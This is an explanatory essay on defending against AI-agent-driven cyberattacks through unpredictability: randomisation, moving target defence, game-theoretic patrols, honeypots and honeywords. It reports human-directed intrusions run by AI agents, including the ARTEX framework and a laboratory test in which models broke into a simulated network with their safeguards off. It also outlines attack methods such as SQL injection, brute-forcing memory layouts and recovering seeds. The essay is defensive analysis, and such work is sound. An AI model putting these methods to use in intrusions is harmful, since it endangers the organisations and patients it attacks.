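# Can weaker defenders stay secure against more capable AI attackers through unpredictability?

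## What it means to defend by being unpredictable

Defending by being unpredictable means arranging a system so that attackers cannot know in advance what they will find there. Most modern operating systems do a little of this by loading programs at random places in memory, so that an intruder with a working attack does not know where to aim it. Other defenders shuffle network addresses or mix fake passwords in with the real ones. The idea is decades old, but a growing number of attackers now use AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a break-in with little human help.

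One such attack hit a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The intruder chose the target and told an AI agent to find a way in, without specifying which services to examine or how to scout them. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider enter database commands through an ordinary input such as a search box. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described the case at a conference in November 2026, and Johnson (2026) reported it in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

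A small hospital with two IT staff might face the same kind of intruder. The hospital has at least one flaw that it does not know about. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight base their analysis in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* on the same assumption, that the attacker knows of a vulnerability and the defender does not. A hospital that knew all its flaws could fix them. The harder question is whether a defender with less skill, speed and computing power than its attacker can still stay secure because the attacker cannot tell how the defender's systems are arranged or which of them are real.

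### Four ways for an attacker to be ahead

"More capable" covers several different leads, and a defence may withstand one of them and fail against another.

Speed here means how quickly an attacker gets from first contact to control. Suppose the hospital changes the addresses of its servers every two hours. This would leave an intruder who takes a day to map the network with an outdated map, but would hardly affect one who takes twenty minutes.

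Breadth of search is the number of possibilities the attacker can try. A person tests the likely entry points and then loses interest, but a program can test every address, every login page and even a forgotten trial server. Long random secrets defend well against a broad search because the defender can make the number of possible secrets as large as the system allows.

Inference is the ability to work out hidden facts from clues, such as a server that answers a few milliseconds too slowly or a password file that looks too tidy. If a system leaks a secret through such clues, making the secret longer won't protect it.

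Discovery means finding a method or route that the defender never considered. The hospital's secrets may then stay safe without protecting it, because the attacker's route did not depend on them.

Speed can even hurt an attacker. An intruder fast enough to try everything will eventually try the fake password, which a slower one with better judgement might avoid.

### What the defender still has

Owning the system gives the hospital a considerable advantage. In an experiment in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), the defender could read the application's code and settings before any attack and try things out on a test copy. It could also check that the real application had nothing at the address of each false page it planned to plant, so honest users had no reason to go there. The attacker could only send requests and study the replies. Real organisations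 often waste part of this advantage. Johnson reports that security experts trace many of the flaws AI agents exploit to decades of neglected upkeep, which has left organisations with old equipment that nobody monitors. A hospital that has lost track of its own servers does not know its system much better than the intruder does.

The defender also holds the *randomisation keys*, the secret random values that fix how a system is currently arranged. One example is the number by which the operating system shifts a program's place in memory. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable a key is, in bits. A key with n bits of entropy has 2^n equally likely values, so a random four-digit PIN has about 13 bits. An attacker who knows nothing about the key and must guess it exactly succeeds with probability 1/2^n on a single guess.

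Evans and colleagues recount an attack that shows how much the number of bits matters. Shacham and colleagues broke into a web server whose memory layout had only 16 bits of entropy, or 65,536 possible arrangements. Trying them one after another took 216 seconds on average. With 24 more bits, the same attack at the same rate would have taken about 115 years, and an attacker a thousand times as fast would still have needed six weeks. The 32-bit machine in the experiment had no room for a key that long. This kind of limit recurs, so a defender can add bits to protect against a broad search only where the system has room for them.

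*Re-randomisation* means replacing the key with a new one while the system is in use. It is the core of *moving target defence*, which repeatedly changes features of a system so that what an attacker has learned stops being true. For example, a hospital might give its records server a new network address every hour.

Finally, the defender can deceive the attacker. A *decoy* is any false asset placed to mislead or expose an attacker, such as a folder of invented payroll data. A *honeypot* is a decoy system or service, such as a fake patient-records server. It has no legitimate users, so every visitor is suspect. A *honeytoken* is a false credential, key or record whose use reveals an intruder. For example, the defender can leave a fake administrator password in a settings file and set an alarm to go off when someone tries it.

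These defences differ from *hardening*, which means removing a real weakness. In the Argentine case, hardening would have meant rewriting the faulty input so that it no longer passed commands to the database. How well these defences work depends heavily on whether they face an *adaptive attacker*, one that knows what kind of defence is in use and adjusts to it, such as an intruder who expects honeytokens and distrusts any password that is too easy to find.

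The Argentine case also shows that it matters what a defender randomises. Shuffling the server's memory would not have stopped the attack, because SQL injection exploits the application's logic, which is the same wherever the program sits in memory. Randomising the database commands might have stopped it. Evans and colleagues mention a technique that adds a random tag to the application's own commands, so that an outsider's commands, which lack the tag, fail. Both defences rely on a secret key, but this attacker would have needed the key only to get past the tags.

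### Kerckhoffs's principle

Hiding things has a bad reputation in security, for a reason that goes back to ciphers. In *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs demanded that a military cipher stay secure even after the enemy had captured the device and learned how it worked. Engineers now take Kerckhoffs's principle to mean that a defender should assume the attacker knows the method and lacks only the key. The method will leak because many people build, sell and operate the same product, and an attacker can usually get a copy. Changing the method afterwards is slow and expensive, while a key is short, belongs to one system, and takes a moment to replace.

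The principle gives a simple test for telling unpredictability from mere obscurity. Suppose the hospital publishes a full description of its defences, except for the random values. Memory randomisation still works almost as well, since everybody already knows that Windows and Linux use it. A staff login page hidden at an address ending in "staff-old" fails the test, because its only protection was that nobody had looked. The same page at an address ending in twenty random characters passes, at least until the address leaks. The hospital hides both addresses, but only the random one leaves the attacker with uncertainty that can be measured and that the hospital can renew by generating new characters.

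Obscurity used to protect systems better than such a weak defense should, because human attackers have limited patience. AI agents have removed much of that protection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November 2026 that a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

Decoys fit the principle less well than keys do. Suppose the hospital stores sixteen administrator passwords, and the attacker knows that fifteen are fake but not which one is real. That uncertainty amounts to four bits of entropy only if all sixteen look exactly alike to the attacker, which depends on how well it reads clues. So a defender can calculate the strength of a random key without knowing anything about the attacker's intelligence, but not the strength of a decoy. However, trying a decoy sets off an alarm, so the attacker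 may get only one guess.

### AI-run attacks in late 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the NCSC warned of a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use what it calls agentic offensive frameworks. These packages let a language model run an intrusion, and were originally built for testing an organisation's own security. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency found attackers with these frameworks work faster than those without them, search exhaustively, learn at once from failures and spend little. The agency also found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploit, and judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen.

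The framework that drew the most attention was ARTEX, an open-source tool that appeared in the summer of 2026. Roh and colleagues note that both criminals and spies were using it in real intrusions by late August. According to an FBI alert of 13 November, reprinted by the *Hays Post* as *FBI warning* (2026), some of those intrusions went from first targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. The alert also lists attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, adds that ARTEX works with any language model, that its users mostly choose cheap Chinese ones, and that they need little expertise. The developer took the code down in October, but copies and a commercial version were already circulating.

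The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to numerous incidents of this kind, some of them at state and local governments. Like the NCSC, CISA says in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that the frameworks change neither the techniques nor the vulnerabilities. It adds that attackers using them target more organisations and try a wider variety of routes.

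The attackers' lead in speed and breadth is well documented, but their frameworks make so many attempts that defenders can detect them fairly easily. The NCSC cautioned that later frameworks may be stealthier. Detection also helps only if somebody responds in time, and a hospital whose two technicians are asleep may not respond within three hours.

The best evidence on discovery comes from a laboratory. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers had not deliberately planted any route for the models to find. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes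 and about $50 of computing, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. A route that nobody planted is not necessarily a new method, since it can consist of familiar techniques in an unforeseen order, but it is enough to get around a defence that hides the wrong thing.

Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, doubts that AI has made attackers much more dangerous. Automation has clearly made them more efficient, Maschmeyer argues, because they can do more with less and do it faster, but there is little evidence that it has made them more effective at getting in reliably, producing the intended result and avoiding detection. Maschmeyer's explanation is that attack depends on deception and defence on detection, and language models are good at detecting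 patterns but poor at original deceit. When a Chinese state-backed group used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and most of the attacks failed. Hackers who used AI to take 150 gigabytes from the Mexican government had to guide the models through more than 1,000 prompts, and a month earlier another group had taken more than 15 times as much by hand.

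Maschmeyer published this argument in April 2026, and parts of it are already out of date. ARTEX needs little human input once it has a goal, so the slow exchange of prompts no longer holds attackers back much. The claim about deception has held up better, because the frameworks in use are noisy and the Zero Energy test was hardly a test of stealth, with nobody there to deceive. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an NCSC official's contrary judgement that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This disagreement matters less for the hospital than it might seem, because even Maschmeyer expects the gains from AI defence to go mainly to large, well-funded organisations, and expects small ones with few resources to suffer most from the attacks.

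### Three views

People disagree about what unpredictability can do for defenders in the hospital's position. Some argue that sound randomness cannot be outguessed, so a brilliant attacker has no better chance than a dull one of guessing a fresh key with enough bits. Others favour false information, because even a very capable attacker has to act on what it finds, and the defender controls much of what there is to find. Sceptics reply that both methods add little compared with repairing weaknesses, because a good attacker will get around whatever the defender has shuffled or faked but cannot exploit a weakness that has been fixed.

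## The view that sound randomness cannot be outguessed

The clearest case for this view is the children's game matching pennies. Two players each lay down a coin without seeing the other's. The first player (the matcher) wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses a penny to the second if they differ. A second player with habits will lose to a matcher who is good at predicting people. But if the second player tosses the coin and leaves it as it falls, the matcher will match only half the time on average, regardless of how many past rounds they have studied or how much computing power they have, because the toss agrees with either choice with probability 1/2.

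Tossing the coin is a simple *mixed strategy*, a way of choosing among actions by chance, with set probabilities. The argument depends on the toss being fair, unrelated to earlier tosses, and hidden until the matcher has chosen. Under those conditions, greater intelligence does not help the matcher guess the result.

### The minimax theorem

Most contests are less symmetrical than matching pennies, but John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a similar guarantee exists for any game with two players and finitely many moves in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

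If the defender has to announce its probabilities before the attacker moves, the attacker will choose the most damaging reply, so the defender should pick the probabilities that minimize its worst loss. If the attacker has to announce first, it should pick the probabilities that leave it with the most after the defender's best reply. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that neither side is worse off for announcing first, even though the other side can tailor its reply. The defender's smallest guaranteed loss equals the attacker's largest guaranteed gain, and this number is the *game value*.

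So a defender can publish its probabilities and lose nothing, as long as each draw stays secret. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, with the draw in place of the key.

### One guard and two assets

Suppose the hospital has one night technician, who can watch either the patient records or the payroll system. One attack comes every night. An attack on the watched system fails and does no damage. A successful attack does 10 units of damage if it hits the records and 4 if it hits payroll.

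Let p be the probability that the technician watches the records. An attack on the records succeeds only when the technician is watching payroll, so the average loss is 10(1 − p). The average loss from an attack on payroll is 4p. Raising p protects the records but exposes payroll, so the larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal. Solving 10(1 − p) = 4p gives p = 10/14, or about 71 per cent, and an average loss of 40/14, or about 2.86 a night.

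With one technician, the hospital can't do better than this, because an attacker that goes for the records with probability 4/14 and for payroll with probability 10/14 collects 2.86 on average whatever the technician does. The best attacker mostly goes for payroll, the less valuable system, because the technician is usually watching the records.

| How the hospital assigns its technician | Average nightly loss to an attacker that knows the plan |
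|---|---|
| Alternates between the two systems | 7 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 5 |
| Always watches the records | 4 |
| Watches the records with probability 10/14 | 2.86 |

Alternating is the worst of these plans because the attacker always knows which system is unguarded, and takes 10 one night and 4 the next. The fair coin does worse here than a fixed routine, so unpredictability helps only with the right probabilities.

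A cleverer attacker does no better against the best mix than one who picks targets blindly. Attacks on the records and attacks on payroll both yield 2.86 on average, so every pattern of attacks does too. The hospital calculated this limit from its own losses, so it also holds for attackers with unusual motives.

The hospital still loses 2.86 every night. If an attacker goes for the records ten nights running, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 97 per cent. The guarantee covers each round separately, so an attacker fast enough to fit in more rounds does more damage without guessing any better. To lose less than 2.86, the hospital would have to change the game, for example by adding a second technician, which would bring the loss to zero.

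### Randomised patrols

Airport police face the same problem on a larger scale. Los Angeles International Airport has more roads and terminals than its officers can cover, and somebody planning an attack can watch the checkpoints for weeks. In August 2007 its police began using ARMOR, a program that decides at random where to put vehicle checkpoints, and in November they extended it to dog patrols in the terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues describe how it works in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*.

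ARMOR treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before acting. The police are the leader, and the followers are several types of adversary, such as terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals, each with its own payoffs and probability of appearing. The program computes the mix of checkpoints that serves the police best, assuming that each type has learned the mix and picks the target it prefers. Officers can override the resulting schedule, and the program alerts them if a change might weaken it.

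In these games, one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, and this can help the leader. Pita and colleagues give a small example where the leader earns 2 when both sides move at once and 3.5 after openly committing to a 50:50 mix, because the commitment changes what the follower wants to do. But unlike the hospital's limit of 2.86, the extra 1.5 depends on the leader having judged the follower's payoffs correctly.

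The probabilities are also hard to set by rule of thumb. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues warn in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* against guarding each target simply in proportion to its value, because an intelligent attacker will adjust. That rule happens to give the right answer for the hospital's two systems. But if the hospital adds a third system worth 1, the rule puts the technician on the records only 10 nights in 15, and the attacker can take 3.33 a night there. The best mix never watches the third system and holds the loss to 2.86.

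The US Federal Air Marshal Service used a successor program, IRIS, to put marshals on international flights, and the Coast Guard used another, PROTECT, to schedule patrols in the port of Boston. When Ordóñez and colleagues wrote, the Transportation Security Administration was still evaluating a third, GUARDS, at an undisclosed airport.

The evidence that such patrols prevent attacks is thin, so the case for them rests mostly on the mathematics. The police gave extremely positive feedback on ARMOR's six-month trial, which ended in February 2008. This shows that officers can work with a randomised schedule and like it, but serious attacks on airports are far too rare for a six-month trial to show how many the schedule prevented. Pita and colleagues claim that ARMOR makes the best use of a fixed number of officers and dogs if the payoffs in the model are accurate, but they don't claim that it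 provides perfect security.

### People as random number generators

If the hospital skipped the software and let the technician pick a system each night by feel, the choices would probably be too predictable. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, note that this is typical of people who try to behave randomly. In two experiments they found the same flaws when the items were not meant to be equally likely, so a technician aiming for 10 nights in 14 would be no safer than one aiming for an even split.

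One much-studied flaw is switching too often. In the experiments reviewed in *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* (2016), people asked for random heads and tails alternated more than chance would. Even a mild habit can be exploited. If a player in matching pennies switches sides 60 per cent of the time, an opponent who always bets on a switch will, on average, win 60 rounds in 100, lose 40, and come out 20 pennies ahead. Measured by entropy, though, the player's choices are 97 per cent as unpredictable as a coin's.

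Competition seems to help people act randomly. In *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity* (2021), people played rock-paper-scissors against a computer, and their choices became statistically indistinguishable from a computer's pseudorandom output. Telling players that the computer was exploiting their patterns didn't improve their randomness further, and the skill vanished once the game was over. The experimenters judged randomness by how far a sequence could be compressed, so a better predictor might still have found something to exploit. *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception* (2017) also partly supports the view that people can be random. Human sequences are clearly biased on the usual measure, which is based on how often short patterns should turn up, but on some other measures they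 look remarkably like those of a fair coin.

A technician choosing a system at the start of a shift gets no round-by-round feedback, so the more pessimistic findings probably apply. But this is easy to fix, since a computer can make the random choice instead.

### When the machine's randomness is weak

Letting a computer make random choices helps only if attackers cannot predict them. Some moving target defences get each new network address from a cloud provider. In *Predictability of IP Address Allocations for Cloud Computing Platforms*, Almohri, Watson and Evans (2019) tested whether attackers could predict the addresses that Amazon and Google assign. As ordinary customers, they requested and released addresses for weeks in seven Amazon regions and on Google's platform. They used the first 70 per cent of each record of addresses to predict the rest.

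The simplest useful method, trying the most frequent address blocks first, generally worked best. In Amazon's most varied region, in Virginia, it found a set of five addresses after about 27,000 guesses, about 30 per cent fewer than the 38,744 needed to try every address seen there.

That saving amounts to only about half a bit of entropy. The small pool was a bigger problem, because 38,744 addresses is just 15 bits, which scanning tools can run through quickly. Google's result was more extreme, with more than 29,000 requests returning only 42 different addresses. This may partly reflect how Google treats a single customer, since the researchers kept creating and destroying machines on one account. Their simulated targets also came from the same accounts as their training data, so a real attacker predicting another customer's addresses might do worse. Providers can also change how they assign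 addresses, and Almohri and colleagues accept that attackers would then have to keep learning.

A stranger case came to light in October 2026. Many systems sign data using elliptic curves that the US government standardised in 2000. Each curve came with a published *seed*, a 160-bit string that fixed part of its definition. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. The most popular story was that an employee had made them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

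Anthropic used its AI model Claude to trace the seeds to drand48, a standard random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by rewriting the procedure from scratch. The seed of the curve P-256, for instance, comes from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda could not explain why the published list skips about half of the seeds that should have qualified.

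These 160-bit strings had far fewer possible values to guess from than their length suggests. Two years contain about 63 million possible starting times, one for each second, which is roughly 26 bits. Allowing a choice among the first 16 suitable seeds for each starting time adds four more bits, so Valsorda puts the total at barely 30.

This doesn't make the curves weaker, because their seeds were never secret. The discovery even counts in their favour. Some people had suspected the NSA of picking seeds that led to secretly weak curves, but the technique they had in mind needed about 70 bits of freedom, far more than this method gave. If a hospital made a secret key in the same way, however, an attacker who guessed the method would have only about a billion possibilities to try. A more capable attacker's lead in inference matters a great deal here because it may help the attacker work out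 that the key wasn't very random, even though it wouldn't help in guessing a random one.

### Short seeds in long games

Nearly every computer starts its random number generators from a short seed, and game theorists have worked out fairly precisely when this is safe.

Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, considered players who don't have enough random bits for every round. Suppose a player has to make 1,000 moves from a 20-bit seed, and the opponent knows the method but not the seed. An opponent with unlimited computing power can list all 1,048,576 seeds and the moves each would produce. After every round it crosses out the seeds that would have produced a different move, then bets on the next move that most of the remaining seeds would produce. Each wrong bet removes at least half of the list, so the opponent makes at most 20 mistakes in 1,000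 rounds. More generally, a player with true random bits for only 90 per cent of the rounds concedes at least a tenth of a penny a round on average.

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended this to every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the best mix for one round requires a certain amount of entropy, optimal play over n rounds requires n times as much. The hospital's mix of 10/14 and 4/14 contains about 0.86 bits, so a year of nights requires only about 315 bits. Valsorda mentions a set of 20 small dice, sold in Taiwanese convenience stores, that gives 51.7 bits a throw, so seven throws would cover the year.

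A system that makes millions of random choices an hour can't roll dice for each one. It normally uses a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. The sequence has no more entropy than the seed, so an opponent with unlimited computing power could work it out by trying every seed. Real opponents have limited computing power, and theorists usually model them as *polynomial-time*, meaning that their computing effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the game. Trying every seed exceeds that limit once seeds are long enough, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible seeds.

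Theorists have proved that secure pseudorandom generators exist if and only if *one-way functions* do. These functions are easy to compute, but no polynomial-time method can reverse them except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. If one-way functions exist, a short seed can replace fresh randomness against any polynomial-time opponent. Budinich and Fortnow showed that in matching pennies, the seed can then grow far more slowly than the number of rounds, for instance as the square root of that number, while the opponent's possible gain stays negligible.

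Hubáček and colleagues proved the converse for all zero-sum games except those in which a player has a single move that is never worse than any other. If one-way functions do not exist (strictly, if even a slightly weaker kind does not), and the number of random bits a player has grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then some polynomial-time opponent can do better than the game value.

In their proof, the opponent plays its own best mix while a learning algorithm uses the moves so far to predict what the player is likely to do next. Once the prediction is good, the opponent exploits it for a single round. One profitable round in n raises the average by only about 1/n, so the theorem guarantees only a "noticeable" gain, a technical term for one that does not shrink too fast as the game gets longer. Hubáček and colleagues left open whether an efficient opponent could achieve a constant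 gain in every round, although one with unlimited computing power can.

No attacker, not even a superintelligent one, can outguess bits that are fresh and truly random. Bits generated from a short seed are secure only against attackers that cannot reverse the function behind the generator. Today's AI systems have computational limits like any other computer, so a well-made generator should stop them too. But this assumes that one-way functions exist, which Hubáček and colleagues call the major open problem of cryptography. An AI that found a fast way to reverse the function could recover the seed and predict every later draw.

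### Moves the game left out

Even perfect randomness protects only against attacks the defender anticipated. Milind Tambe, who helped develop ARMOR, says in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* that the airport was most worried at the time about a vehicle bomb. Random checkpoints on the approach roads make sense against that threat but do little against an attacker who arrives by another route.

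Suppose the hospital has forgotten about an old test server that holds a copy of most of its patient records, worth 8 to an attacker. The technician still chooses between the two known systems with the right probabilities, but an attacker that finds the server takes 8 every night. If the hospital had known about the server, it could have included it in the draw and held the average loss to about 4.44.

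## The view that false information protects the weaker side

A random patrol misses the forgotten test server because the hospital can't include a system it doesn't know about. People who favour deception argue that fake servers can help protect the real one even if the hospital never learns it exists. Suppose the hospital sets up four fakes that look like old test machines. An intruder looking for neglected machines now finds five. If it can't tell them apart, it has a four in five chance of trying a fake one first and setting off an alarm.

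The argument is that an intruder knows only what comes back when it scans an address, opens a file or tries a password, and the defender controls much of that. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) argue in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* that this makes decoys a powerful tool. A more skilful attacker draws better conclusions from the same replies, but skill doesn't help it identify a fake server that replies exactly as a real one would.

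Decoys also produce few false alarms. Most intrusion alarms have to pick out odd behaviour among thousands of legitimate actions, so they often go off for nothing. Ghifiardi (2026) notes in *Optional Traps* that decoys have no legitimate users, so any contact with one strongly suggests an intrusion. This helps defenders with few staff, such as a hospital whose two technicians can't investigate a hundred doubtful warnings a day.

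### Diverting, slowing and detecting

A decoy can divert an attacker from real assets, slow it down, or reveal it. The same decoy may do one of these well and the others badly.

A decoy such as a honeypot diverts attackers from real targets by looking easier to attack or more valuable. Diversion works only while the attacker's time or attention is limited. If the hospital runs ten real servers and ten indistinguishable fakes, an intruder with time for five machines will waste about half its effort, but one with time for all twenty will still reach every real server.

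Slowing an attacker means using up its time, even if it later finds the real asset. A honeypot can respond slowly or offer endless folders to search. The delay is useful if the attacker has a deadline or the defender uses the extra time.

A defender can detect an intruder who touches just one decoy. An intruder who picks three of those twenty servers at random has about an 11 per cent chance of hitting only real ones. Honeytokens are mostly used to detect intruders rather than delay them, since trying a fake password takes only a few seconds.

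### Honeywords

The clearest example of detection is a scheme for stolen password files that Juels and Rivest proposed in *Honeywords* (2013). A well-run system stores a *hash* of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file guesses likely passwords, hashes each guess and looks for matches. After a match, the thief can log in as that user without raising suspicion.

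Juels and Rivest suggest storing, for example, 20 hashes for each user. One comes from the real password and 19 from *honeywords*, decoy passwords that the system makes up. A separate, well-protected server called the honeychecker stores only the position of the real password's hash. When somebody logs in, the main system finds which hash the typed password matches and sends its position to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if the position is wrong. A typing error will normally match none of the hashes, so the login fails without an alarm.

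A thief who has cracked all 20 still has to pick one. Juels and Rivest call a method of making honeywords *ε-flat* if ε is the highest probability any attacker has of picking the real password. With 20 words, the lowest possible ε is 1/20. At that value, a thief who tries one word gets in 5 per cent of the time and sets off the alarm the other 95 per cent. Twenty possibilities would be quick to search if wrong tries didn't set off the alarm.

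The 5 per cent figure assumes that the thief cannot tell the decoys from the real password. If the real password is "Rex2014!" and the 19 decoys are random strings, the thief will see which one a person chose. Even poor honeywords can reveal large-scale theft, though. A thief who picks correctly three times in four has only about a 6 per cent chance of entering ten accounts without an alarm, but a 75 per cent chance of entering a single administrator's account.

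Honeywords do not stop a thief who tricks a user into revealing the real password. Juels and Rivest also assume that the thief has not stayed inside the system, where it could watch people type. If the thief also reads the honeychecker's list, the system is only as secure as it was without honeywords. Like randomisation, the scheme therefore relies on a secret.

### Stoll's false files

Defenders used bait on computer networks long before anyone proposed honeywords. In August 1986 an intruder attacked the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, where the astronomer Clifford Stoll worked. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*, the first clue was a 75-cent accounting error. Stoll (1988) recounts in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* that the laboratory decided to let the intruder in and watch. Over the next ten months the staff saw the intruder attack about 450 computers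 and enter more than 30.

Telephone technicians traced the calls to a German city, but the intruder always hung up before they could find the line. So the laboratory invented memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme, and attached alarms to them. The staff chose this subject because the intruder had been searching other computers for words such as "nuclear" and "sdi". The intruder spent more than an hour reading the files, long enough for the technicians to complete the trace. A few months later, someone wrote to a secretary who existed only in the false files, asking to join the mailing list. In March 1989 a West German official announced the arrests of three hackers, who had allegedly sold military passwords to the Soviets.

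The memos slowed and exposed the intruder, but only because people were standing by to trace the call. They also drew on months of observation, and a hospital facing a three-hour attack would not have that much time.

Later researchers turned such improvisations into standard tools. Lance Spitzner, one of the first to promote honeypots against insiders, defined them as resources whose value lies in their unauthorised use. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers left tempting files on public file-sharing services and recorded downloads from 80 internet addresses within a month. Real attackers do look for such bait, but the downloads don't show that it protected anything, which would require a comparison with and without decoys.

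### The Tularosa study

The best such comparison with human attackers used professional red-teamers, whom organisations pay to attack their own networks. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes the design. Each participant worked alone against an identical copy of a simulated company network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. About half the participants also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines do but refused every login and exploit. The researchers separately varied whether they told participants that the network might contain deception, which produced four groups of 28 to 35 people. The later analysis covers 123 of the 139 participants and excludes the rest mainly because of a late start and faulty data collection in two sessions.

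The table gives the average number of successful exploits that people in each group reported.

| | Not told of deception | Told there might be deception |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| 50 decoys | 2.3 | 1.9 |

If decoys made no difference, a gap this large between the two rows would arise by chance in only about one in 90 studies. However, the figures depend on how diligently participants reported, and 13 per cent sent no messages during the day. Other measures show smaller effects in the same direction. With decoys present, participants targeted an average of 22.8 real machines instead of 32.0, and sent a quarter less data to real machines.

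The effect on actual theft is less certain. Thirteen of the 63 people without decoys took valuable files, compared with six of the 60 with decoys. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), although it is described as significant in the paper's discussion.

Detection looks stronger, because everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. But the most sensitive alert went off at a single packet of data, so anyone who scanned the whole network would have triggered it. An attacker who already knew the right server's address might not have triggered it.

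Most surprisingly, among people facing decoys, those whom the researchers had warned aimed a common attack tool at twice as many decoys (3.4 on average, against 1.7) and set off their first alert after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception. One of these participants wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." This person was the only participant to identify any decoys correctly, but also mistook several real machines for decoys.

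Only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues count this as further evidence of slower progress, but the warning may simply have made people more careful. Warning participants about decoys that did not exist had no statistically significant effect, although some blamed deception for their failures.

The study has other limits. Participants had one day, while more than half said their usual jobs last a week or longer. They faced no risk of arrest, and no defenders responded to the alarms. The researchers also tested many measures and left out non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so some findings may be due to chance. On the other hand, the decoys were simple, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect more realistic ones to work better.

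*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, found a similar pattern when the deception was inside the computer, which gave false answers to certain commands. Fewer people completed a data theft, and those who did took longer. None of the participants knew about the deception, so the study can't show what effect a warning has.

### Honeyquest

Kahlhofer and colleagues tested diversion more directly, with a questionnaire for 47 people, of whom 35 were security professionals and 12 played in hacking competitions. The questions showed the kinds of text an attacker sees during a break-in, such as a list of files or the technical header of a web page. Participants marked the lines they would attack and the lines they suspected were traps, knowing that some questions contained traps. They fell for traps in 37 per cent of their answers and recognised them in 15 per cent. They also suspected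 traps in 9 per cent of answers about text that had none.

For five of the traps, participants saw the same real weakness both with and without the trap beside it. Across 216 such pairs of answers, they marked the weakness for attack 87 times without the trap and 68 times with it. The share of answers marking the weakness fell from 40 to 31 per cent, a relative reduction of 22 per cent, which is the study's headline figure.

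Only two of the five traps, a header that seemed to reveal an internal server and a fake developer token, had a statistically significant effect on their own. The 216 pairs came from at most 47 people, so they are weaker evidence than 216 independent tests. Participants spent a median of 19 seconds on a question and did not attack anything, while a real intruder could look again. The study supports the claim that traps draw attention away from real weaknesses, but the real weakness was still visible, and most participants who would have found it without the traps still did.

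The answers also suggest what makes bait effective. Nearly half the responses to a file called "passwords.txt" marked it as a trap, while names containing "backup" or "config" aroused less suspicion. Very subtle traps mostly went unnoticed. Real weaknesses attracted more attacks than fake ones, which Kahlhofer and colleagues take as support for *honeypatching*. A honeypatch fixes a flaw but makes the system respond as if it were still there, so the defender is still alerted when someone tries to exploit it.

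### Would AI agents be easier to fool?

Many of the red-teamers' difficulties were human, such as frustration, self-doubt and repeating an attack that had already failed. Researchers disagreed about whether language models would be easier or harder to mislead.

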